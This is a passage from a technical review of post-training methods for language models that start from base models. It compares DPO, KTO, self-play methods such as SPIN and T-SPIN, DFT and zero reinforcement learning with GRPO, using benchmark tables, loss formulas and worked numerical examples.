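| KTO | 18.28 | 48.98 |
| SimPO | 47.01 | 54.94 |

DPO added 28.6 points to the lightly tuned model and 16.4 to the instruct model. As in the POET experiments, the training data also differed. The lightly tuned model trained on UltraFeedback, and the instruct model trained on pairs of its own responses, which a small reward model had ranked. The lightly tuned model may have gained more because it had less post-training, because of its data, or both.

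The instruct model had also been through Meta's own post-training, so it had less left to learn from general preference data. Equal gains in win rate also don't represent equal improvements. Going from 10% to 39% mostly means fixing bad answers, while going from 38% to 54% means overtaking a strong opponent on requests where both answers are decent. Which model gained more also depends on the benchmark. DPO raised the lightly tuned model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 13.7 points and the instruct model's by 15.4. On MT-Bench, it raised the lightly tuned model's score from 5.47 to 6.54 and slightly lowered the instruct model's, from 6.78 to 6.73.

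A fairer comparison keeps the preference data the same. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback for three model families. These are their AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Family | After light SFT | Then DPO | Instruct model | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 6.56 | 6.70 | 23.46 | 25.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.40 | 12.58 | 38.28 | 40.21 |
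| Qwen2-7B | 7.62 | 10.20 | 34.09 | 35.63 |

The lightly tuned model gained more in two families and less in the third, and all the gains were small. DPO also lengthened the responses in all six cases, from 167 to 235 tokens for the lightly tuned Llama-3 and from 326 to 393 for the instruct version. Longer responses after DPO therefore occur in tuned models as well as base models, but the rambling seems to occur only in base models.

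In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), Mistral-7B's gains from DPO depended heavily on the data. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, DPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 1.5 to 4.6 in the base setting and from 14.8 to 17.1 for the instruct model, so the base setting gained slightly more. With the data from the Zephyr recipe, the base score rose from 0.6 to 5.9 and the instruct score from 14.8 to 24.3, so the instruct model gained almost twice as much.

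Final scores are more consistent than gains. In every comparison here, DPO from the instruct model scored higher than DPO from the lightly tuned one. In Huang's results, the instruct model with no further training scored about the same as the lightly tuned model after DPO, and far higher than the lightly tuned model after KTO. One pass through a public preference dataset evidently doesn't replace a developer's full post-training.

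Preference optimisation may add very little to a model that is already instruction-tuned. When Saeidi and colleagues started from Mistral's instruct model, SFT on UltraChat gave an MT-Bench score of 7.47, DPO and KTO both gave 7.51, IPO gave 7.60, and CPO gave 7.08. The choice of method mattered much less here than it had for the base model.

### Can KTO skip SFT or not?

Both 2024 studies found that KTO worked without SFT, while the 2025 study found that it had the same cold-start problem as DPO. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference. The evidence in the KTO paper comes mainly from Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, but KTO alone also did well on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are about as large as the model in the 2025 study. Training settings don't seem to explain it either, because Raghavendra and colleagues report a learning rate and a β that match what Ethayarajh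 and colleagues recommend for KTO at this scale.

GSM8K, which all three studies used, is the best clue to why the findings differ. KTO without SFT came within 2.3 points of SFT followed by KTO on Llama-3-8B and beat it on Mistral-7B. Those tests put eight and five worked examples in the prompt, respectively. The 2025 study used none, so the model had to produce step-by-step solutions from a description of the format. KTO may well leave a base model able to solve the problems but unlikely to begin a solution without an example in the prompt, which would make both findings correct.

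This doesn't explain the chat results, where worked examples didn't help the KTO models. A judge of chat responses accepts good answers in many forms, so a model can do well without learning a particular one. The chat training data, UltraFeedback, also has over 60,000 pairs on many subjects, three times the largest budget in the 2025 study. Like DPO, KTO has trouble when good and bad responses share a format, because it raises the probability of the shared opening in one and lowers it in the other. The 2025 mathematics data probably had this problem throughout, while UltraFeedback's responses come from several models and vary more in how they begin.

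The evidence that KTO can skip SFT is reasonably good for general chat with plenty of varied data, and for benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt. It is poor for tasks where the model has to produce a specific kind of reasoning unprompted. DPO has done worse than KTO from base models in most but not all direct comparisons, though it can also work, as with its 60% win rate on OpenAssistant.

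None of these studies tested a base model released after 2024. Olmo 3's base model was mid-trained on data that includes instructions and reasoning traces, so it would probably begin a step-by-step solution far more often than Mistral-7B and might have a milder cold-start problem or none.

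## What happens when self-play starts from a base model?

Preference optimisation needs someone to judge which responses are good. Self-play fine-tuning avoids this by treating the model's own responses as bad, which also keeps the bad responses close to on-policy. But a base model's responses may be copied prompts or lists of questions. Training against them could teach the model to answer requests, or just to avoid lists.

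### How SPIN works

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced the best-known version, SPIN. It needs only an SFT dataset and a model that has already trained on it. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model responds to prompts from the dataset.
2. Each of its responses becomes the rejected half of a pair, and the dataset's response to the same prompt becomes the chosen half.
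3. The model trains on the pairs, and the result generates the responses for the next round.

The loss for a pair is the DPO loss, with the previous round's model as the reference:

$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

Here *y* is the dataset's response, *y*′ is the previous model's response, *p* is the model in training, *p*_old is the previous model, and λ corresponds to DPO's β.

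One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a question about how people commute in Southampton. The SFT model wrote that 55% of commuters use cars and gave percentages for three other kinds of transport. The dataset's answer began "I don't have access to current data" and then named buses. After a round of SPIN, the model opened in a similar way and gave no percentages. The SFT model's response and the dataset's answer are both fluent, so the model can learn something about content from the pair, but it may also just copy the opening of the dataset's answer. After three rounds, when asked about the economy of Horsham, the model said it had no recent data and then cited growth forecasts from a PwC report that it may have invented.

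The experiments started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, which is Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat, and reused 50,000 of UltraChat's prompts. The table gives the average over six benchmarks and the scores on two of them, GSM8K and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions).

| Model | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model (starting point) | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 |
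| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 |

SPIN raised the average benchmark score by five points without new data, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it. More than three quarters of SPIN's gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

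The GSM8K gain may mostly be a recovery of what the model lost during SFT. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang and colleagues measured a score of 37.68 for Mistral-7B before any post-training, also with five worked examples in the prompt. If the two measurements are comparable, SFT on UltraChat lowered the score by about eleven points and SPIN raised it by about the same amount. Saeidi and colleagues' comparison did not include a score for the base model. Of the four methods they applied to base Mistral-7B, only KTO, at 42.15, scored above 37.68.

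Chen and colleagues didn't try SPIN on a base model. They present it as a way to get more out of SFT data once further SFT has stopped helping.

### What the theory predicts for a bad start

Chen and colleagues prove that if training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, and the network can represent the result, the new model is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

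where *p*_data is the distribution of responses in the dataset. Responses that the model writes too rarely become more likely, and responses that it writes too often become less likely.

Suppose again that a prompt allows only two outcomes, an answer or an echo. The dataset contains the answer 90% of the time, the base model gives it 1% of the time, and λ is 2. A random pair has the answer from the dataset and the echo from the model with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the reverse with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The loss is smallest when the margin between answer and echo equals the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, ln 891 = 6.79. Dividing by λ gives 3.40, so the log-odds of the answer rise from −4.60 to −1.20. The model's probability of giving the answer therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.23 in the first round, then to 0.62, 0.79 and 0.85 in the next three rounds.

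Each round closes a fraction 1/λ of the remaining log-odds gap between the model and the dataset, or half of it when λ = 2. With λ = 1, the first round would reach the dataset's distribution from any starting point. The formula therefore implies that a base model doesn't need SFT before SPIN.

However, the formula describes real training poorly. If λ is less than 1/2, each round overshoots the target by more than the original gap, and the model never converges. Chen and colleagues' appendix gives β, which appears to be another name for λ, as 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5 for the last. At 0.1, the exact update would cut the echo's share from 0.99 to about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, and the next round would bring it back to almost 1. The experiments showed no such swings, presumably because two passes through the pairs at a small learning rate stop far short of the loss minimum.

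The theory also can't explain why SPIN would do better or worse than SFT. The SFT loss is smallest when the model matches *p*_data too, so with unlimited data and perfect training, both methods would produce the same model from any starting model. Any difference between them, and any effect of the starting model, must come from limited samples and incomplete training.

### What a base model's pairs can teach

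SPIN samples one response per prompt in each round. In the two-outcome example, 99 out of 100 first-round samples are echoes, so the pairs contain almost no information about which of the model's possible answers are good. Pairs from an SFT model, like the one about Southampton, mostly compare one answer with another.

The loss might also fall too early, because a model can distinguish an echo or a list of questions from an answer by format alone. With λ = 0.1, a margin of 4 requires the chosen response to gain 40 in log-probability relative to the rejected one. If the rejected response opens with a list number and the chosen one doesn't, lowering the probability of that opening from 0.5 to 10⁻¹⁸ would be enough. The pair's weight in the gradient would then be below 0.02, even though the model had learned nothing about how to answer.

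This is only a hypothesis, since neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured how much of the margin comes from the opening tokens. Wang and colleagues did find a related mismatch when they ran SPIN from the SFT model. In the second round, nearly half of the samples had higher rewards, as the loss defines them, but lower log-probabilities. So even when it starts from an SFT model, SPIN can reduce its loss without making the dataset's responses the more likely ones.

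### SPIN on base Mistral-7B

Wang and colleagues also ran five rounds of SPIN from base Mistral-7B, using 50,000 UltraChat prompts. The table compares the results with those from the same training on the SFT model, and includes their own method, T-SPIN. Scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Training | From base Mistral-7B | From the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 42.51 | 38.56 |
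| SFT on 200,000 examples | 44.17 | 42.01 |
| SPIN, best round | 42.60 | 41.14 |
| SPIN, last round | 42.32 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN, last round | 45.02 | 43.47 |

SPIN barely improved the base model, with scores ranging from 41.30 to 42.60, but it improved the SFT model by up to 2.6 points. This difference isn't good evidence that SPIN needs an SFT start, because the base model scored four points higher than the SFT model to begin with. SPIN's best result from the SFT model is still below the base model's score before SPIN.

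GSM8K and IFEval, whose requirements a program can check, account for most of the four points. The SFT model scored 2.76 on IFEval, compared with 23.63 for the base model. The prompt format may explain the SFT model's low score. Wang and colleagues used plain-text headings for the instruction and response, but Hugging Face had trained the model with chat markers. Some of the SFT model's gain from SPIN could therefore come from adapting to a new template.

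Most of the ten benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they barely measure whether a model writes a sensible answer and stops. IFEval is more informative here. When SPIN started from the base model, its IFEval score stayed between about 22 and 26, except in the fourth round, when it fell to 18.31. SFT raised the score to 33.22, but with four times as many examples. The results have no error bars, so differences of about a point in the averages are hard to interpret.

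*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) reports a small gain from gemma-2b, which, judging by its name, is the pretrained version of Google's Gemma. Alami and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters for three rounds with a variant of SPIN. When the rejected responses came from the two most recent models, the average over six benchmarks rose from 46.65 after the first round to 47.60 after the third. When they came only from the latest model, the average stayed between 46.57 and 46.69. According to Alami and colleagues, the official SPIN code also mixes responses from the two most recent models, though the published algorithm doesn't mention this.

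The experiment also gives a rough idea of the noise. The two settings are identical in the first round, because the only earlier model is the base model, but their GSM8K scores were 19.33 and 18.20. The averages differed by 0.02, so a gain of one point in the average may be real. The results include no score for the untrained model or for SFT, so they don't show whether SPIN was a good use of the data.

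The variant's reference mixes the previous model with the original one. When the original model had more than a fifth of the weight, the trained models stayed too close to it and hardly improved from round to round.

### A third response and no reference model

T-SPIN changes SPIN in two ways. It adds a third response, *y*₀, written by the model as it was before the first round, and it drops the reference model. Its loss is

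$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = -\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y' \mid x)}\right) - c\,\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

The weight *c* is zero in the first round, when *y*′ and *y*₀ come from the same model, and 0.1 after that. The scale α is 1.

Wang and colleagues added the third response to make training more stable. As the model improves, its responses become hard to distinguish from the dataset's, and the first term provides less training signal. They point out that SPIN's loss is the same for every model when *y*′ is identical to *y*. This is true of a single pair, but it doesn't mean the whole loss becomes uninformative when the two distributions match, because separate samples would still differ. Chen and colleagues prove that when the distributions match, the current model is already at the minimum. The instability in practice probably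 comes from noise in a limited number of samples.

The third response, *y*₀, may also help a base model. If it is a list of questions, later rounds keep making such lists less likely even after the model has stopped producing them.

Dropping the reference should also matter more for a base model. Suppose the dataset's answer starts with a log-probability of −200 and the model's own echo starts with −20, and training moves them to −180 and −40. With λ = 0.1, SPIN's margin is 4 and its loss is 0.018, so the pair has almost no further effect. Without the reference, T-SPIN's margin is −180 + 40 = −140 and its loss is about 140, so the pair keeps its full weight until the answer is nearly as probable as the echo.

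T-SPIN did improve base Mistral-7B, raising its IFEval score from 23.63 to 36.50 by the fourth round. That was slightly above the SFT result, and T-SPIN used a quarter as many prompts. Most of the gain came in the fourth round, as the score was only 26.33 after the third. Wang and colleagues tested T-SPIN's two changes to SPIN separately only when starting from the SFT model. After five rounds from that model, T-SPIN averaged 43.47, a version without the third response averaged 41.79, and SPIN averaged 40.62.

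T-SPIN's benefit over SFT is clearest in a comparison with equal data, which again started only from the SFT model. With 50,000 examples, T-SPIN averaged 42.56 after two rounds and SFT averaged 40.65 after two passes. T-SPIN used more compute because it had to generate the responses it trained against.

The format can change slowly. When asked for a thank-you card, the untrained model replied with ten questions. After one round of training, it wrote three numbered paragraphs thanking different charities. After two, it asked five questions and then wrote a letter under the heading "Extended Response". After three, it wrote only a letter. This is one sample, and it may come from the SFT model, but two rounds of training against lists evidently didn't remove them.

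### Adding SFT to the loss

In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models and Preference Data*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on base Mistral-7B, all without a separate SFT stage. They used the 61,000 preferred responses in UltraFeedback as good responses and discarded the rejected ones. To get bad responses, they prompted the base model to act as an unhelpful assistant.

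Their own method, Discriminative Finetuning (DFT), has the loss

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \tau \log \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}$$

The first term is the SFT loss, and the second penalizes the probability of other responses. The penalty sums over every possible text, so it can't be computed exactly, and the program estimates it from the sampled bad responses. The table shows the results on GSM8K and IFEval and the average over seven benchmarks.

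| Method, from base Mistral-7B | GSM8K | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.26 | 49.72 | 61.79 |
| SPIN | 46.02 | 23.11 | 57.80 |
| KTO | 43.97 | 38.08 | 59.53 |
| SimPO | 2.58 | 18.85 | 51.40 |
| SimPO plus the SFT loss | 42.53 | 43.62 | 60.13 |
| DFT | 48.22 | 51.20 | 62.84 |

SPIN came within two points of SFT on six of the seven benchmarks but did far worse on IFEval. SPIN's IFEval score of 23.11 is close to the 23.63 that Wang and colleagues measured for Mistral-7B with no post-training, though the two studies may have scored the test differently. Guo and colleagues note that their result differs from that of Chen and colleagues, who began with an SFT model, and attribute the difference to the starting model.

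This is the most direct evidence that SPIN fails to teach a base model to follow instructions, but it isn't a full test of SPIN. SPIN normally samples from the model without telling it to be unhelpful, and it generates new responses every round. Guo and colleagues instead reused DFT's bad responses for all the self-play methods, apparently in a single round.

SimPO's collapse is a reason for caution about T-SPIN because SimPO also has no reference model. Dropping the reference therefore can't be enough to make self-play work from a base model. T-SPIN's first round differs from SimPO mainly by not dividing log-probabilities by length or requiring a minimum margin. It is unclear whether those differences explain the opposite results, because the data, templates and learning rates differed too.

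Adding the SFT loss to SimPO raised its GSM8K score by 40 points and its IFEval score by 25. All the methods with an SFT term beat those without one on IFEval, which suggests that a base model mainly needs to be trained directly towards good responses. KTO did best of the methods without an SFT term, as it often did on ordinary preference data. Guo and colleagues gave KTO a higher learning rate than the other methods, so it may have moved further from the base model.

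DFT's formula alone doesn't explain its gain over SFT. Guo and colleagues got the best results with τ = 1. At that setting, the sum is the total probability of all possible texts, which is 1, so the second term is zero and the exact DFT loss is the same as the SFT loss. The one-point gain must therefore come from how the program estimates the penalty, which in practice lowers the probability of a few deliberately bad responses. The estimate uses a running average over training steps, and removing the running average lowered the benchmark average from 62.84 to 52.45.

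Merging the stages made little difference to the benchmark average. When Guo and colleagues ran SFT and then DPO on the same dataset, including the rejected responses this time, the average was 62.98, almost the same as DFT's. On AlpacaEval 2, DFT did worse than SFT followed by either DPO or SimPO. DFT avoids a separate SFT stage, but like CPO it still trains on thousands of good responses, so it isn't evidence that a base model can do without them.

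### Self-play on generated problems

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits what SPIN can achieve, because it can at best match the data. Other self-play methods avoid this limit by having the model write the problems as well.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a single model invents small Python tasks and then tries to solve them. For example, it may write a program and an input, then predict the output. Running the program gives the right answer, so the method needs neither example responses nor a judge. The model gets the highest reward for inventing tasks that it solves only occasionally, and none for tasks that it always or never solves. The main experiments started from base models, including Qwen2.5-7B and its coding version, and the training improved their performance in both mathematics and coding.

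*R-Zero* (2025) starts with two copies of the same base model, mainly the 4- or 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. One copy writes mathematics problems and gets the most reward when about half of the other copy's answers to a problem match its most common answer. The other copy then trains on these problems, using that most common answer as the label. No program checks the labels, and they became less accurate as the problems got harder.

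Starting from a base model causes less trouble in these methods because the score depends on whether the answer is right. A list of questions gets no reward, and a correct solution becomes more likely whenever the model produces one, whereas SPIN treats both as rejected responses. But the model still has to write some valid problems and solve some of them before there is anything to reinforce. Qwen3's pretraining data included generated questions and instruction data, so Qwen3 was probably much more likely to do this than Mistral-7B. The success of these methods therefore doesn't show that SPIN would work on the same models, or that R-Zero would work on an older base model. Reinforcement learning on fixed problem sets depends on the starting model in the same way, and there is much more evidence for that.

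### When the model judges its own responses

Programs can't check the responses to most everyday requests, such as a request for a thank-you card. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself as the judge. The model writes several responses to a prompt and scores each out of five against written criteria. It then trains with DPO on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The next round repeats the process with the new model.

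Yuan and colleagues ran SFT on the base model Llama 2 70B before starting self-play. They trained it on 3,200 conversations from OpenAssistant and a smaller set of examples of scoring a response and justifying the score. Adding the scoring examples to the conversations raised the model's agreement with human rankings of two responses from about 65% to about 79%.

Judging is an instruction-following task. The model has to read a request and a response, apply the criteria, and finish with a score that a program can extract. A base model might instead continue the response, write another request, or never give a score. Any score it does give may have little to do with the response's quality. In SPIN, the dataset determines which response is better, so a poor starting model produces pairs it learns little from. But a poor judge can label the worse response as better, and DPO then trains the model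 to write more like the worse response.

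## Can reinforcement learning start from a base model?

A program that compares an answer with a known solution is much more reliable than a base model judging its own responses. Most zero RL experiments therefore use mathematics problems, for which such programs are easy to write. These experiments provide the best evidence that a model can skip SFT, but some have failed on base models that seemed suitable.

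### Scoring responses in groups

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an extra network to predict how well a response will score. GRPO instead compares several responses to the same problem. The model writes a group of *G* responses, a program gives each a score *R*ᵢ, and each response gets an advantage:

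$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

"Std" is the standard deviation of the scores. Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in responses with negative ones. Suppose one response in a group of eight is correct and scores 1, and the rest score 0. The correct response has an advantage of 2.65, and each of the others has −0.38. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

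A base model can produce a lot of groups like that even if it is good at the task. As an invented example, suppose a model solves 40% of problems and, independently, writes only 5% of its answers in a format the program can read. It then earns a reward on 2% of its responses, and a group of eight has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of containing at least one rewarded response. If the model still solved 40% of problems but wrote 95% of its answers in a readable format, it would earn a reward 38% of the time, and about 98% of groups would contain both successes and failures.

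SFT is one way to get from 5% to 95%. Developers can also change the scoring, and the next table shows how much that helps in the example.

| Format and scoring | Responses that score above zero | Groups with mixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5% readable, reward only for readable correct answers | 2% | 15% |
| 5% readable, extra reward for the format alone | 5% | 34% |
| 5% readable, program finds the answer in any format | 40% | 98% |
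| 95% readable, reward only for readable correct answers | 38% | 98% |

If the grading program accepts answers in any format, reinforcement learning gets as much signal from a base model as from a model that already knows the format. But the training then doesn't teach the model to write readable answers.

GRPO also limits how much one batch of responses can change the model. Once a token in a good response becomes, say, 20% more likely than when the model wrote the response, GRPO stops pushing its probability up. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach it. The limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens, and a base model that seldom reasons step by step can only learn to do so more often if those tokens become more likely.

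*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with variants of it on a base model of 104 billion parameters. Two of the variants, DAPO and CISPO, strengthen the signal for rare tokens. Both were much faster than GRPO at reducing the share of groups in which every response failed. They were also less stable than GRPO. CISPO learned fastest and was the most prone to collapse.

### R1-Zero

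DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The prompt described a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks before answering. It specified one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer, and it contained no worked examples. A rule-based program rewarded correct answers and gave a further reward for using the tags.

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked and revised its steps.

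But the solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. The reward did not penalize this, since a correct solution in a mixture of English and Chinese scored as well as a clear one. DeepSeek therefore started R1 with SFT on readable solutions and added a reward for staying in one language. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, according to figures from Tang and colleagues. In mathematics, the extra stages seem to have improved presentation much more than accuracy.

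### Templates that hide what a model can do

Many groups repeated the experiment in early 2025, mostly with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked whether these models behave like base models. They gave several models 500 competition problems without a template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the problem or just continued the text.

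The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the researchers consider it a nearly pure base model. Both DeepSeek-V3-Base and the Llama model answered more often with R1-Zero's template. These results cast doubt on the replications that used Qwen2.5, but not on R1-Zero itself.

The Qwen models got worse when they had a template. The next table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, before any reinforcement learning.

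| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The problem alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions directly followed by answers, since the training data is known to include question-answer pairs from chat models. If so, a plain question matches the format of the pretraining data, and adding the template makes the prompt less like that data.

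They then ran reinforcement learning on the smaller model with each prompt. With a suitable set of training problems, all the runs reached a score of about 40. That is about 32 points above the untrained model's score with R1-Zero's template, but only about 7 points above its score when given the plain problem. Most of the 32-point gain came from undoing the damage the template had done. Reporting only that gain would make zero RL look far more powerful than it was.

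Which training problems worked best also depended on the starting prompt. With R1-Zero's template, training on a narrow set of easy problems led to a lower final score. With Qwen's template, the best result came from training on GSM8K's grade-school problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder test problems. Such easy problems can hardly have taught the model advanced mathematics. Liu and colleagues conclude that training mostly reinforced correct reasoning the model could already produce.

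They also question two popular signs that reinforcement learning creates new reasoning abilities. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but the responses that included reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

The growth in response length may partly come from a flaw in GRPO. The algorithm divides each response's contribution to the update by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. A base model that tends to ramble is therefore penalized least per token for its longest wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy didn't suffer. With the corrected algorithm, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B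 to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME in 27 hours on eight GPUs.

### Ten base models and the cost of a strict format

*SimpleRL-Zoo* similarly criticizes the Qwen2.5 models, which it found were already good at following instructions and checking their own work. It applied zero RL to ten base models, including Llama-3-8B, two Mistral models and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Most became more accurate and wrote longer responses, though the two changes did not always occur together. The study also reports the first "aha moment", a sudden appearance of self-checking, in small models outside the Qwen family.

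Matching the difficulty of the problems to the model helped make this work, because a weak model given hard problems produces mostly groups in which every attempt fails. Relaxing the format requirements also helped. The study found that rewards for a rigid format, such as putting the final answer in a box, restricted exploration and lowered the final performance of models that initially followed instructions poorly.

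This is consistent with the earlier example, in which an extra reward for the format more than doubled the share of useful groups. In that example, 38% of the responses were correct but unreadable to the scoring program. A strict program scores them no better than nonsense, and if another response in the group earns a format point, their advantage is negative. Training then makes correct reasoning less likely because of how the answer was laid out. The same rule does almost no harm to a model that already uses the format most of the time.

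A format reward is probably safest when the base model already produces the format fairly often. R1-Zero's tag reward is consistent with this, because the template described the tags in plain words and DeepSeek-V3-Base was a large, capable model.

### Why Llama gained less than Qwen

Llama base models have usually gained less from zero RL than Qwen models have. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B improved only slightly. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that during training, the Llama model tended to give a final answer before doing any reasoning, and its outputs became repetitive.

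Answering before reasoning is a particular problem for this kind of training. A model that guesses immediately is sometimes right, and GRPO then raises the probability of every token in that response, including those that give the answer without reasoning. Unless the group also contains careful solutions, the update can't favor them, even if they would have succeeded more often.

Both studies then changed the pretraining instead of adding an SFT stage. Liu and colleagues continued pretraining the Llama model on mathematical web text, and trained one version further on problems joined to their solutions. Both versions gained much more from reinforcement learning than the original did. *OctoThinker* mid-trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, then used a falling learning rate to train three versions on short reasoning, long reasoning, or both. The study concludes that this made Llama a suitable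 starting point for reinforcement learning, and it found that more mid-training led to better results afterward.

These experiments show that the difference between Qwen and Llama comes mainly from the training data, since the Llama models kept the same architecture. They also weaken the claim that SFT is unnecessary, because a model trained on problems joined to their solutions has already had much of what SFT provides. Replacing SFT with such mid-training also takes far more tokens. A million SFT conversations of the average length in Olmo 3's data pool contain about 830 million tokens, and *OctoThinker*'s first phase used about 240 times that number.

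### Zero RL with a trillion parameters

In the largest published attempt, Tang and colleagues applied zero RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, Ant Group's trillion-parameter base model. They gave one point for a correct answer and another for the right tags, sampled 16 responses per problem, and gradually raised the length limit from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. After this stage, the model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME. A smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, scored 65.3% after the same stage. More capable base models help in zero RL, though these two may differ in ways other than size.

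The researchers then used the trillion-parameter model's own solutions as SFT data. They sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model remove redundant parts. Fine-tuning the original base model on these solutions raised the score to 88.1%, and a second stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5%.

R1 used R1-Zero's solutions in a similar way, which suggests a narrower meaning of "zero". Reinforcement learning can discover the solutions without human examples, but an SFT stage is still a convenient way to shorten them and restart from a clean model. The researchers report that plain zero RL made the reasoning unreadable and redundant here too.

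The final scores are good but not the best. On the 2026 AIME, the model scored 92.5%, higher than one of the eight leading models in the paper's comparison. The other seven scored between 94.6% and 98.3%. The comparison also doesn't show whether skipping human-written or borrowed SFT data was a good idea, because the researchers didn't train a version of the same base model on such data before reinforcement learning.

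Liu and colleagues and several other groups dropped the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference model, because a program that checks answers stays accurate however far the model moves. But Tang and colleagues found that training of their 104-billion-parameter model collapsed without the penalty. Small numerical differences between the program that generated the responses and the one that computed the updates grew until the reward fell sharply.

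Their penalty was too weak to keep the model close to its original behavior. Its coefficient β was 0.0001, and they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model every 400 steps. In the earlier two-outcome example, moving a base model from answering 1% of the time to 90% gave a divergence of 3.8. At this β, the penalty for that change would be about 0.0004, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

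### Two results from the same 8-billion-parameter model

Outside mathematics, the results are more mixed. Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, did very well in one study and collapsed in another.

In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained this model and the 14-billion-parameter version on about 300,000 mathematics and science problems and 36,000 prompts from ordinary conversations. For the problems, a model checked the final answer against the known one. For the conversations, which have no known answers, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B scored each response from −5 to 5. The table compares the results with those of Alibaba's own instruct versions when their "thinking" mode is off.

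| Benchmark | 8B, zero RL | 8B instruct | 14B, zero RL | 14B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.2 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 86.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 65.0 | 63.6 |
| WritingBench | 7.7 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.0 | 29.1 | 59.7 | 31.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.2 | 66.5 | 70.6 | 70.9 |

Models trained without SFT therefore did better than the official instruct versions at general chat and writing. This is evidence against the view that a model needs SFT before it can become a good assistant.

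The comparison favours zero RL in one respect, however, because the zero RL models reason at length before they answer and the instruct models, with thinking switched off, do not. Zeng and colleagues left out the thinking mode because Alibaba had trained it on reasoning from much larger models, and they say their own models' reasoning doesn't yet match that. Alibaba had also trained the Qwen3 base models on instruction data before zero RL.

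Training on a mixture of tasks worked better than training on either type alone. When the researchers trained only on problems with known answers, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.5 on Arena-Hard after 450 steps, compared with 84.8 for the mixture. When they trained only on conversations, responses suddenly became much longer after about 50 steps because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, but the reasoning did not improve. They stopped that run at about 150 steps. Even with the mixture, they had to penalise answers that were longer than the reasoning before them.

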